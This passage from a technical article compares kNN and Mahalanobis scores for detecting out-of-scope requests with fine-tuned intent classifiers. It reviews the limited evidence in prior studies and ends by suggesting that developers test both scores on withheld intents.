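That comparison makes the predictor look better than it is, because the best of eight detectors, picked with hindsight, has an advantage over a single detector. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the reduction was about 36% for near and intermediate OOD images and 65% for far ones. For ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones. So there is no established way to choose between kNN and the Mahalanobis score for a fine-tuned text encoder using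 only the known data.

### Thin evidence on intents

Direct comparisons of kNN and the Mahalanobis score on intent data are hard to find. The comparisons by Podolskiy et al. and Talur et al. covered other detectors. Uppaal et al. used CLINC150 only as a source of OOD requests, which the detectors had to distinguish from newsgroup posts.

The closest to a direct test is an early BiLSTM experiment by Xu, He and colleagues. On SNIPS with a quarter of the intents known, the local outlier factor did worse than both Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance to the class means. But it also did much worse than kNN on CIFAR-10, so this result may understate how well kNN could do on intents.

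Podolskiy and colleagues attribute Euclidean distance's poor results on CLINC150 to the fact that it ignores correlations between features. The kNN score ignores them too, so there is some reason to expect the Mahalanobis score to beat kNN there. If fine-tuning pulled all the training requests of an intent onto their mean, the nearest stored request would lie at that mean, and kNN would reduce to Euclidean distance to the nearest mean on unit-length features. Real clusters are not that tight, and scaling to unit length might also help, so kNN could still do considerably better than the Euclidean score Podolskiy and colleagues tested.

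However, kNN had the higher AUROC on the news categories, which suggests that it may work better for requests that resemble the known intents. With very few training requests, kNN also has the advantage of not needing a covariance matrix, but if an intent has only five examples, the nearest one may be a poor guide to how users phrase it.

A developer can compare the two scores with little extra work, since both use the same training features and neither requires changes to the classifier. The test on withheld intents described earlier would suit this comparison, which could also include the unit-length Mahalanobis score.
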